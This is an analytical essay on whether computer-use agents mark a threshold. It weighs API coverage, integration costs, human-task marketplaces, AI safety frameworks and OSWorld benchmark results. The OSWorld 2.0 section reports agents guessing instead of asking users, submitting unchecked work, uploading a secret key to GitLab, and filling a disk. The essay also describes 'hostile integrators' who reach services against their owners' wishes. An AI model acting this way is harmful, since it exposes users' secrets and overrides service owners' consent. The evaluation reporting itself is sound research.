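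T1 has to be about the owner's work, because integration can happen at either end. In the iPad test, the terminal agent found `order_now` by trial and error. Nobody had connected the agent to the catalogue beforehand, but ServiceNow had built the endpoint. One can also reject the definition, since a human trader who deals only on exchanges relies entirely on systems that others built for that purpose, and few people would say that this trader can't act independently.

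T2 is a factual claim about how many services have no API, or have one without the function an agent needs, and how much those services matter.

T3 depends on what "open" means. An agent with GUI skill, like a person, can usually use a web page without the owner building anything more, but it still needs the owner's permission. The owner can require an account, forbid automated use or block visitors that look like bots.

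Older software makes it harder to call this a threshold of kind, because robotic process automation (RPA) already filled in forms on screens. But no earlier program could handle a wide range of unfamiliar screens without being set up for each one. Computer-use agents have crossed a threshold of kind if using a service that nobody has prepared for them counts as a type of action, but not if the type is defined by its result, such as a finished booking or payment. A developer could already have written a script to produce that result.

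Ang Li argues that GUI skill is indispensable, and has a commercial interest in it as chief executive of Simular, which makes a computer-use agent called Sai. In *The Case for GUI Agents*, Li (2026) accepts that coding agents can handle roughly 80% of the most common and predictable tasks, but gives no source for the figure. The remaining tasks involve old software and companies that withhold APIs to protect their data. Li adds that this long tail tends to contain the most valuable work, which would matter more than the 80% if true, but the essay gives no evidence for it.

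Li also predicts something like a tipping point. After the next big improvement in GUI agents, and once ordinary consumers can use them, adoption could be as explosive as ChatGPT's. The essay quotes Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, who expects computer use to favour "hostile integrators", companies that connect their products to another firm's service against its wishes. Acharya, who invests in software start-ups, is describing a business plan based on T3.

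Even so, Li recommends using the terminal when possible and the GUI when a task requires it, and Bechard and colleagues give almost the same advice. They disagree mainly about how valuable the tasks that require the GUI are.

### If every service had an API, or none did

If every service had an API that could do everything its screens can, T2 would be false, and GUI skill would not give an agent access to any more services. Bechard and colleagues want software companies to let programs do through the API whatever a user can do through the interface. If every company did so, GUI skill would lose most of its economic value even though agents had become no worse at it. A rocket's ability to reach orbit, by contrast, does not depend on what anyone does to balloons. The importance of GUI skill therefore depends on services as much as on agents.

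Suppose that no service had an API. N1 would be false, because trading algorithms could not send orders to an exchange and shops' servers could not send charges to a card processor. The only automation would be scripts written for particular screens. A computer-use agent would be the first program able to buy, sell and rent more or less wherever a person could. Even a sceptic would find it hard to deny that this was a threshold.

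The actual economy is somewhere between the two. Some of its largest flows of money, such as share trading and card payments, already run through APIs, which favours the sceptics if the measure is dollars. Counting services, or jobs that fail because one service is unavailable, could give a different answer.

### Paying people to click

An agent that can't operate a graphical interface might hire someone who can. Say it has a wallet and access to APIs, and needs to cancel a subscription on a website that has no API. It posts the job on a marketplace, a person logs in and clicks "cancel", and the agent checks the confirmation and pays. In principle, this agent can use every service that a person can. Learning to use GUIs would then save it time and money, but wouldn't let it do anything it couldn't do before.

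Software without GUI skill can still reach such services this way, though supporters of a threshold can fairly question how well the method works. Somebody still has to operate the screen. Instead of depending on the website's owner, the agent now depends on a stranger, who needs the account's password, and on a marketplace that offers an API.

For years, programs have paid people to do small tasks on screen. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research on services that employ people to solve CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per thousand. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for almost any task. Through its API or MCP server, an agent can search for people, post a paid task (a "bounty"), accept an applicant, inspect evidence of the work and release the payment.

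Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers, but on February 20, Mehta and Deshkumar found only 303 public bounties. Requesters had posted 99 through the API or MCP and 204 through the website. Only 37 had the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a bounty and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a similar experience in which a reporter earned nothing.

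Even the 99 may not all have come from AI agents, since a person can post through an API too. The count could also miss agents that posted through the website, because they would look like human visitors.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) provides the best later count, finding 779 listings for actual tasks on May 31, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The platforms' labels attributed 676 to humans and 72 to agents or bots, which had posted under only 20 names. These labels are unreliable, since all 99 bounties from the API and MCP in the February sample were labeled "human". Of the 779 listings, 404 had the status "cancelled", and even an active listing is not a completed job. Among rival markets, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none.

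Three-quarters of the listings labelled as coming from agents asked for something in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled human, and many were for field research. The agent-labelled listings were posted under so few names that this difference may not hold up, but GUI skill would not replace that kind of work anyway. About a quarter of all 779 listings asked workers to sign in to, verify or post from an account on another service, which is closer to hiring someone to operate a GUI. On the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman advertises live projects such as an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics companies.

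The marketplace exists, but there is little evidence that agents use it to get past graphical interfaces. Its existence counts against a strict threshold of kind, but is much weaker evidence about practical importance. The median bounty in February offered $25 per worker, and the agent would also have to wait for an applicant and check the result. If the agent could operate the interface itself, many small jobs that were too expensive before could become worthwhile. Hiring a worker also doesn't settle who is responsible. An agent has no legal identity, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, so someone else must be the party to the contract with the worker.

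### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities at which they intend to take stronger precautions. If GUI skill were an important marker for severe risks, one might expect these frameworks to include it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, none of which depends on the interface a model uses. Two are about help with making chemical or biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and that have such extensive access to sensitive assets, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is about automated research. A model would reach it if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at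 a competitive cost.

OpenAI also starts from the harm. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication among the subjects that need more research before OpenAI tracks them. These two are closer to an agent supporting itself in the economy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

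In September, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this means that, "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The tools could include a terminal, a browser or both.

The absence of GUI skill from these thresholds only weakly supports the sceptics. The frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, so they would probably leave out GUI skill even if it transformed ordinary commerce. GUI skill could also bring a model closer to an existing threshold by giving it access to more systems. Access is part of Anthropic's threshold for sabotage and of OpenAI's description of what Astra can do.

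## Services that offer no API

The case for a threshold rests partly on premise T2, that many necessary services can be used only through screens made for people. If such services are few, unimportant or about to gain APIs, operating screens adds little lasting value. T2 also covers services whose APIs have gaps, such as ServiceNow, or cost too much for the people who need them.

### Why rare work stays manual

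In a 2018 paper on robotic process automation (RPA), van der Aalst and colleagues explained why so much office work had not been automated. They group cases into the same type if the same procedure can handle them, then rank the types by frequency. A few types are very common, followed by a long tail of rare ones. Typically, they write, about 20% of the types account for 80% of the cases.

Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a month, of 100 types. The 20 most common types make up 800 cases, an average of 40 each, and the other 80 make up 200, an average of 2.5 each. If connecting the computer systems costs the same for every type, the connection for a common type is used 16 times as often as the connection for a rare one. So the office pays to connect the systems for the common types and leaves the rest to its staff, who read data from one system and type it into the next. The paper calls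 these people the "glue" between systems.

The paper's example is van der Aalst's move from a university in Eindhoven to one in Aachen. Each university had separate systems for salaries, pensions, teaching, research and finance, and someone had to add, change or remove his details in all of them. A larger university hires hundreds of people a year, which makes the typing tedious, but the three researchers considered it impossible to combine all the information in a single system.

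RPA took over work that was repetitive but too infrequent to justify an integration. Van der Aalst, in *Process Mining and RPA*, later called it "the poor man's workflow management solution" because it was cheaper than traditional automation and so made more work cost-effective to automate. For the least frequent work, even an RPA script cost more than it saved, so people kept doing it themselves. A computer-use agent needs no script, so it could automate some of this remaining work.

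The 80/20 split is a rule of thumb, and the paper offers no data for it. The split also describes types of work, whereas T2 is about services. A rare job may run on a very popular service, and a supplier may use an obscure portal every day. But according to the paper, rare cases take much longer than frequent ones, so the rare 20% could account for well over 20% of the labour. This gives some support to Ang Li's claim that the tail holds the most valuable work, though time spent is not the same as value.

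### When an integration pays for itself

The long-tail account can be turned into a formula. Let *g* be the cost of one run through the GUI, *a* the cost of one run through an API, and *F* the one-off cost of building the integration. After *n* runs, the GUI has cost *ng* and the integration *F* + *na*. The two totals are equal when

*n* = *F* / (*g* − *a*)

and after that the integration is cheaper.

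Researchers who put the same tasks through both routes measured run costs of *g* = $3.97 and *a* = $1.22, a saving of $2.75 a run. If the integration costs $5,500 to build, it pays for itself after 2,000 runs. If coding agents cut the cost to $55, it does so after 20. Both values of *F* are illustrative, and nobody should read them as estimates of what integrations cost. They show how long a user would have to wait:

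| How often the job comes up | Time to break even at *F* = $5,500 | Time to break even at *F* = $55 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times a day | 20 days | Within a day |
| Once a day | 5.5 years | 20 days |
| Once a week | 38 years | 5 months |
| Once a month | 167 years | 20 months |

At the higher price, only frequent work justifies an integration, as in the long-tail account, but at the lower price a monthly task does too. This is the best argument that cheap code, rather than screen-reading, will take over most of the long tail.

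The formula leaves out maintenance. If someone has to spend $550 a year keeping the integration working, the user needs 200 runs a year to cover that, and a monthly job never breaks even. *g* will also change. *Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?* (Serafini, Amble and Zhou, 2026) describes a method that several companies use to lower it. The agent works through the screens once, the system saves its steps as ordinary code, and later runs use that code. The system calls the model again only when something breaks. If this brought *g* down to $1.50, an API would save only 28 cents a run, and a $5,500 integration would need about 19,600 runs to break even. If *g* fell below *a*, no integration would save money.

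A bigger problem is that the person who would benefit from an integration often can't build it. The formula assumes the user can choose to bear *F*, but when someone else runs the service, the owner has to bear it and the savings go to other people.

### Flights, menus and school tenders

Dhruv Batra made the most detailed recent case for T2 in a 2026 conference talk, which AI Engineer's *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs* (2026) reproduces with a transcript. Batra has a commercial interest in the conclusion because he is co-founder and chief scientist of Yutori, which builds browser agents (Chain of Thought podcast, *Most of the Web Will Never Get APIs for AI Agents*). Yutori advertises "Access without an API" to vendor portals and government systems.

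Batra starts with flight search, where APIs work better than graphical interfaces. An agent looking for business-class flights from Miami to Palma de Mallorca in August has no reason to click through Google Flights, because companies that collect flight data already accept the route and dates as a structured request and return a structured list. Batra finds it bizarre that people use flight search to show off computer-use agents.

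Batra's next example is a diner who wants to know whether a restaurant has gluten-free dishes. He shows three restaurants' websites. The first has its menu as text in German, which is easy for a language model to read. The second has a button that opens a text PDF. The third is in Spanish and is mostly photographs. A visitor has to recognise "Nuestra carta" as the link to the menu, which is a gallery of blurry images. Batra says that ChatGPT struggled to read them even after he downloaded them. An API for gluten-free dishes would need a clean list of dishes and ingredients, which the restaurant may never have made.

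The business example is a company that wants to sell laptops to schools and would like to ask each US school district, of which Batra estimates there are 15,000 to 20,000, whether it is buying now. Ithaca's schools have a portal that the agent must navigate. Another district lists its tenders in nested menus, under finance, then purchasing, then current solicitations, as a scanned PDF with no text layer. A third requires a freedom of information request, after which the staff scan the email they received, put the scan on Google Drive and attach the documents. Batra finds it absurd to expect these people to run an MCP server.

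The break-even formula shows why nobody has solved this with integrations. A seller who checks 15,000 districts every month makes 180,000 runs a year, but only 12 per district. If every district's website needed its own integration at $5,500 each, the seller would pay $82.5 million to save about $500,000 a year. At $55 each, the integrations would cost $825,000, which the seller would recover in about 20 months.

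Some of these cases don't need an agent that can operate a GUI. A terminal agent can download a menu image or a scanned PDF with one command and pass it to a model that reads pictures. The difficulty with the blurry Spanish menu was reading it. Batra also shows a basketball score on NBA.com that is missing from the page's initial code because the browser fetches it afterward from another address. A terminal agent could fetch the score too if it found this address, much as one found `order_now` in the iPad test. A browser agent couldn't get the information from the district that requires a freedom of information request either, unless it could send an email and wait.

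Batra's case is stronger where the agent has to do something on the page. In one of his demonstrations, an agent checks whether a shop's 22% discount code works. It takes 20 to 40 steps to find a qualifying product, add enough of it to the cart, enter the code and look at the new price. Shops have little reason to offer an API for this. Someone could write a script for one shop, but it would not work at another.

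Batra puts the number of active websites at about 200 million, out of roughly a billion. This gives a sense of scale but is little evidence for or against T2, since most of these websites are not needed for anyone's work.

### What the official figures count

Governments and industry bodies have published figures relevant to T2, but most don't count APIs. The *State of digital government review* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the broadest UK source and includes a survey of over 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. It found that 47% of central government services and 45% of National Health Service (NHS) services lacked a digital pathway and relied on methods such as phone calls and paper forms. The environment department alone had more than 500 services that used paper forms.

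These percentages are weak evidence for T2 because they include services that have neither an API nor a screen for the public. If a form exists only on paper, GUI skill doesn't help an agent fill it in until the government puts the service online, and at that point the government could also build an API.

The same review estimates that about 28% of central government's systems are "legacy", for example because they are out of support or impossible to update. Individual organisations reported shares from 10% to 60%. About 15% of respondents could not estimate the share, and nobody keeps a comprehensive record. Old systems are less likely to have a usable API, but they can have one. The driver licensing agency still handles 45,000 items of post a day, and its APIs receive 4 billion requests a year.

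*Joining up the dots* (2025), a smaller British study by the Government Digital Service, looked at APIs directly. It summarises eight weeks of interviews and questionnaires in government departments. API readiness varied a lot but was "generally quite low". Dedicated individuals had done some good work, but elsewhere a lot of data was shared manually. The summary gives no percentages.

The review also reports that people can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but that case workers then retype each application into several separate legacy systems. These workers are the "glue" in the long-tail account. An agent that could operate the screens could take over the typing right away, without new software from the suppliers, because the department already has logins for all the systems and the right to use them.

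American health care has the best numbers. CAQH (2025), a health industry organisation, surveyed more than 600 providers and insurers covering 63% of insured people about how they exchange routine paperwork. "Fully electronic" exchanges go from one organisation's computers to the other's in a standard format. These are the shares for medical insurers:

| Type of exchange | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
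| Submitting a claim for payment | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Checking a patient's coverage | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Asking for approval before treatment (prior authorization) | 31% | 35% | 40% |
| Sending supporting documents | 29% | 32% | 24% |

The table roughly matches the long-tail account, but within a single industry. Claims are frequent and uniform, and nearly all are sent without anyone using a screen. Prior authorization and supporting documents vary more, and most of those exchanges still need a person. However, CAQH measures which methods people use, not which are available. A standard electronic format for prior authorization already exists, and medical providers could save 15 minutes per request by using it instead of fax, email or post, according to CAQH (2026).

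The remaining requests go through web portals, which CAQH classes as "partially electronic", or by manual methods. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, reported from a 2024 survey that providers sent 45% of medical prior authorization requests by phone, fax or post. Subtracting that figure from CAQH's remainder suggests that portals handle roughly 15% to 20% of requests, though the estimate is rough because the two surveys used different samples. A computer-use agent could take over that share as things stand. More requests could move to portals if agents made them easier to use, but in this example manual methods account for more of the gap than the missing API does.

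For private business the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Serafini and colleagues, who work for the venture capital firm a16z and so have an interest in this market, interviewed companies that use computer-use agents in production. The agents work in government and insurance portals, on retailers' websites and in old office systems. One company that collects data on consumer goods runs 15 to 20 million automated portal interactions a month. It uses hand-written scripts for most of them and an agent when a retailer's redesign breaks a script. Serafini and colleagues don't estimate how many business systems lack an API, and the number can't be inferred from their examples. Their list of typical work includes IT tickets in ServiceNow, where Bechard and colleagues found an extensive API, so companies evidently use screens in some places where they could have used an API.

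Together, these figures support a weak form of T2. Many services that people need have no API in practical use. The figures don't measure how many of those services have an on-screen interface that an agent could use instead.

### Interfaces written by AI

The number of services without an API may also be shrinking, since AI can now write the missing interfaces. In *CLI-Anything*, Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) argue that it makes little sense to train agents to click through software built for human eyes, and propose giving each program a command line instead. In their method, a coding agent looks for the code that does the program's work beneath the windows and buttons, and identifies which internal function each button triggers. It then writes a tool that calls those functions directly and returns results in a structured format. By June 2026 their catalogue had 65 such tools, along with 18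 command-line tools from other developers.

For Blender, a 3D graphics program, the tool has 54 commands, such as `material create` and `camera add`. Blender already had a scripting interface, so the tool mostly translates commands into calls to that interface. The card game Slay the Spire II was harder because it had no such interface. The catalogue includes a small add-on that runs inside the game, reads the player's cards and the enemies' intentions, and accepts 24 kinds of action from outside. So it is possible to create an API for a program whose maker never provided one.

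Yang and colleagues concede that agents may still need the screen for some programs, such as those that hide their internal state, have no internal operations to attach commands to, or produce results that can only be checked visually.

An independent test was hard on their tools. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, tried several interfaces on 368 tasks in eight desktop applications, including Blender and the spreadsheet program Calc. An agent solved a task if any of its three attempts produced a correct file. The comparison included each application's own software development kit (SDK), which is its programming interface for human developers, and a new system called ANIS. To build an interface, ANIS lists everything the running application can do, tries the operations out, and keeps those whose effects are still there after it saves and reopens the file. It can later combine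 steps that agents often perform together into a single command. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the results were:

| Interface | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| The application's own SDK | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single commands only | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with combined commands | 74.5% | 21,200 |

Missing commands caused 98.7% of CLI-Anything's failures. For example, its tool for the mapping program QGIS had no direct way to create a page layout for printing. So an interface written by AI can be as incomplete as one written by a vendor. ANIS did much better, with more than 20 times as many commands.

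These results show that AI can improve an interface, and make it much more efficient to use, when a programming interface already exists. All eight applications came with an SDK, and ANIS beat it by only six percentage points overall. On Blender and the design program FreeCAD, the SDK did better than ANIS. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about software that has no programming interface.

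ANIS gives some idea of what *F* might become. Its coding agent took between 17 and 36 hours per application. Wu and colleagues report no price, but Serafini and colleagues estimate that running a computer-use agent costs roughly $6 to $8 an hour. At that rate, an interface would cost about $100 to $290, which is much nearer to $55 than to $5,500. Coding agents may cost considerably more per hour, so this is an order-of-magnitude guess. But one interface covers a whole application, and all its users can share it.

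The main limit of both methods is that they require access to the software itself. The researchers ran the applications on their own computers, where they could inspect and modify them, but a company selling laptops to a school district can't install an add-on in the district's purchasing system.

### Enterprise software without a screen

Some service owners are opening their systems to agents. Salesforce, which sells software for tracking customers and sales, announced on April 15, 2026 that agents could use its platform without a browser, according to PPC Land's *Salesforce Headless 360 kills the browser and opens everything to AI agents* (2026). "Headless" software runs without a screen. A month earlier, Parker Harris, one of Salesforce's founders, had asked why anyone should ever log into Salesforce again.

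Salesforce is inconsistent about how much the change covers. Its headline claim in the announcement is that everything on the platform is now an API, an MCP tool or a command, but further down it refers only to "the capabilities your agents need most". *What Salesforce Headless 360 Means For Developers* (Winkelmeyer, 2026), a post on the company's blog, promises "every major Salesforce capability". The narrower versions are more believable, and they imply that minor functions used by only a few customers may not be covered.

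Salesforce is also the sort of company that Batra expects to provide APIs. His claim is about the long tail, and he accepts that the most popular websites may well offer them. But obscure institutions often use popular software. Britain has more than 320 local councils that negotiate their own technology contracts, and from outside each looks like a separate, rarely visited service. According to the government's review, a small number of suppliers provide most of the software for child social care and for elections. If one of them added an API, it could give agents access to many councils' systems at once.

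The review reports that older suppliers put up barriers to sharing data and that the high cost of APIs significantly hinders the councils' digital plans. In such cases the supplier could provide access but would rather charge for it. An agent that works through the software's ordinary screens would give a council another option, and perhaps a better bargaining position, provided that the council's contract with the supplier allows such use.

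### Institutions that change slowly

Batra anticipated the argument that coding agents could write the missing APIs. He agrees that an agent with unrestricted access to an institution's systems should eventually be able to write one. But the institution won't give anyone that access, and writing the code doesn't authorise its use or change how the staff work. Some offices still send each other faxes. On this view, even if *F* fell to zero, the school districts would still have no API. Other owners refuse agents on purpose, and proposals such as WebMCP, which would let websites offer tools to visiting agents, also depend on the owner's cooperation.

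Britain's Government Digital Service found that approvals and legal agreements were key barriers to faster data sharing, with several levels of sign-off needed before one department could see another's data. Sometimes the law is the obstacle, as when a British business applying for a new vehicle operating licence must advertise in a printed local newspaper.

Batra predicts that companies will build the missing APIs on top of the existing web. A customer would send a structured request to a browser service, hundreds of browsers would click through the websites, and the customer would get structured data back. Batra hopes that this will eventually cost less than a penny per task. The service would look like an ordinary API to the customer but would rely on GUI skill to work. Yutori hopes to sell a product of this kind.

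His argument doesn't apply to software that people run on their own machines, where they need nobody else's approval. He is also too pessimistic about institutions that face a deadline. A US federal rule requires insurers in several public programmes to offer an API for prior authorization by January 1, 2027. CAQH's *FHIR + Interoperability Chartbook Module* (2025) reports that 63% of medical insurers were developing one in the summer of 2025, while only about 20% of health care providers had reached that stage. CAQH calls these findings "directional", and the percentages suggest that only about 16 insurers answered. CAQH also calculated the 20% without counting over 100 providers that had not begun or did not know whether they had.

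The survey also asked both groups what share of their requests they expected to go through the new APIs. For 2027, the insurers expected an average of 60% and the providers 33%. For 2028, the providers expected 41%, which would leave more than half of their requests to the older electronic format, web portals, phones and fax machines.

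## How well agents operate screens

If a service offers only a graphical interface, an agent must operate it reliably to replace a human user. By autumn 2026 the best agents completed most short desktop tasks but fewer than half of the long ones. Much of the evidence comes from OSWorld, a family of tests that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong first released in April 2024. The scores are easy to misread, partly because agents can do many of the tasks with little use of the screen.

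### How OSWorld sets and checks a task

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced 369 tasks, but most evaluations use 361 because the other eight need Google accounts. Each task begins with a script that sets up a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and may open files or programs on it. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, a presentation is already open and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

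The agent receives a screenshot or the accessibility tree and replies with short pieces of Python code that move the mouse and press keys. When the agent reports that it has finished, a script compares the state of the machine with a target state. The agent can reach that state by any route, but it gets no credit for a partly completed task. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the required feature, and the agent passes these by reporting that they can't be done.

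Most of the tasks are short. A task of median length, such as filling the background layer of an image with green, takes six actions. People in the original study took a median of two minutes per task. Only 5% of tasks take more than 50 actions. One of these, which takes 104, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

### From 12% to 86%

In the original tests, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.2%, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website. The lab corrected many of the tasks in July 2025 and called the new version OSWorld-Verified. The blog Future Humanism (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model to pass the human score. The June figures below come from a compilation by R&D World (2026), and the August figure comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy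 of the official ranking.

| Date | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original tests | 12.2% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Claude Fable 5 had one run, at most 100 steps per task, and no separate channel for running code. Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads the full ranking with 90.2%, but that ranking also includes systems with extras such as a code channel.

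These scores exceed the human baseline of 72.4%, as *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) notes, but that baseline dates from 2024, before XLANG Lab rewrote most of the instructions and checking scripts. People would probably do better on the corrected tasks too. The human testers were also college students, and Epoch AI suspects that some of them were learning programs, such as the image editor GIMP, as they went. So 72.4% is a poor estimate of how an office worker would score on software they use every day.

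### Epoch AI's audit

One of Epoch AI's researchers classified every task by hand, and another checked a random sample. They found that about 15% of the tasks require only a terminal. In one, the user asks for help closing a frozen word processor from the command line. In about another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with a script. For example, it can get full marks for filling each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it by running a few lines of Python.

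Agents do use code instead of the GUI when they can. On the official leaderboard, agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the GUI. Epoch AI also observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for spreadsheets in a setup that gave it no such tool. Fable 5 may therefore have used code in its run too, even though it had no dedicated tool for doing so.

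A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Fable 5 completed every task in both groups by writing code. Those tasks make up 45% of the test, so the other 55% must have supplied the remaining 41 points of its score:

(86 − 45) / 55 ≈ 75%

Even on the assumption least favourable to the agent, it completed about three-quarters of the tasks that really need a GUI. This estimate assumes Epoch AI's percentages are still roughly right for the August 2026 version, and there is no human score for the same subset. The audit undermines the claim that agents have overtaken people at using screens, but the agent's results still indicate considerable GUI skill, at least on short tasks.

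About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, which Epoch AI considers normal for an AI benchmark. Some errors caused correct answers to fail. In one task, the agent must find cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checking script also requires a noon pickup time, which the instruction doesn't mention. Other errors allowed poor answers to pass. When a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click on, the agent passes if it zooms out by any amount, even to an illegible 10%.

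Many other instructions were ambiguous but not wrong. One task asks the agent to align a textbox on a slide. One researcher thought this could mean either moving the box or aligning the text inside it, while the other thought it more clearly meant aligning the text, which is what the checking script expects. An agent that moves the box fails the task even if it operates the presentation program correctly. Another 10% or so of the tasks rely on live websites, so their difficulty changes when the sites do.

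With this many flaws, differences of a few points near the top of the ranking mean little. A score of 90% may be close to the maximum for a faultless agent, depending on how many errors XLANG Lab has since corrected. OSWorld-Verified was useful for tracking progress while scores were rising from 12% to 70%, but it can no longer distinguish an agent that is good at short tasks from one that could work unsupervised for an afternoon.

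### Workflows of an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators published in June 2026, tests agents on 108 workflows. These take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the tasks in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 per task in the original.

In one workflow, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old reimbursement portal. It reads the company's guidelines to find the right account codes, then works out the correct amount from messy receipts and matches it with orders in an email inbox and charges at a bank. The form asks for employee details that the user hasn't given, so the agent has to find them in a previous claim. While the agent is working, a new email changes what it should submit. Two of the records disagree, so the agent should ask the user before it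 sends the claim.

To make the evaluation repeatable, the researchers built their own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions from a limited set of facts. The evaluation then runs an average of 27 checks per workflow on the final state of the files and services. The full-completion score, which the researchers call "binary", counts a workflow only if it passes every check. The partial score gives credit for each check passed.

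About 90% of the workflows came from a small team of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Few came from professionals in those fields, because interviewing them was expensive. The workflows are realistically long and messy, but may not be typical of any particular job.

These were the results in June for six of the seven models, each in its better setup and with up to 500 steps per workflow:

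| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average cost per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

Opus 4.8 completed over 83% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified but about a fifth of these workflows. The number of chances to slip doesn't explain the drop, though it can explain why language models seemed to master five-digit sums suddenly. If an agent passed each of 27 checks independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would complete a workflow about once in ten million attempts. To complete 20.6% of them, it would have to pass about 94% of the checks. Some workflows must therefore go entirely right while others go badly wrong, perhaps because one early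 mistake spoils many later checks.

Agents still do much worse on longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model the researchers plotted completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

### Lost constraints and unchecked work

The researchers concluded that agents handled individual actions well but lost track of the job as a whole. They forgot conditions stated at the start, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They did worst when a workflow depended on information nobody had given them, like the employee details in the expenses claim. Clicking in the wrong place, a common problem for early agents, explains few of the failures.

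Agents also do very little to fix mistakes. Recovery and repair made up less than 7% of the activity of every model the researchers analysed.

Some completed tasks had side effects. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to the code-sharing service GitLab, including a secret key that someone had left in one of the files. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task and filled the disk. Both agents operated the software competently, but a careful assistant would have paused before acting.

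Agents also did much of the work in these workflows without using the GUI. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs or files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and 37% on the GUI. GPT-5.5 did well where the data had a clear structure, but missed conditions that appeared only on the screen. These shares come from one run per model, and the models differ in many other ways, so they can't show which approach is better. *OSWorld 2.0* does suggest that frequent switching between the GUI and other methods goes with poor results, since MiniMax M3, which switched most, scored zero on 45% of the workflows.

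### Full completion and partial credit

Several higher scores have circulated since June, but most of those around 70% are partial scores. Epoch AI charts full completion and keeps the partial score separate. OpenAI's headline score for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is 72.6%. This is a partial score on the workflows that run without internet access, according to the table in *GPT-6 Astra*. The most comparable June figure is 54.8%, but it comes from a different set of workflows.

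In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) gave both kinds of score for its own models, which Vellum, a software company, reproduced on its blog. Both labs used versions of the test from August:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic |
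| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70.2% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 65.7% | OpenAI |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores for Claude Opus 5 differ by 5.2 points. OpenAI used the official settings, and says in a footnote that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading. The difference is more than twice GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 in OpenAI's figures, so combining the two sets of results would not give a reliable ranking of the companies' models.

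Astra's partial score is also an unreliable guide to its full-completion rate. In June, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7, but its full-completion rate was five percentage points lower.

The best reported rate of full completion doubled in about three months, from 20.6% to 41.7%. The test changed between the two sets of results and no model appears in both, so the true improvement is uncertain. Much of it is probably real, because OpenAI's models also improved under a fixed setup, from 65.7% to 72.6% in a single generation. Even the best model still gets at least one thing wrong in more than half the workflows.

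A nearly finished workflow still saves time if a clerk checks and completes it, but full completion is a better measure for deciding what to leave to an agent unsupervised.

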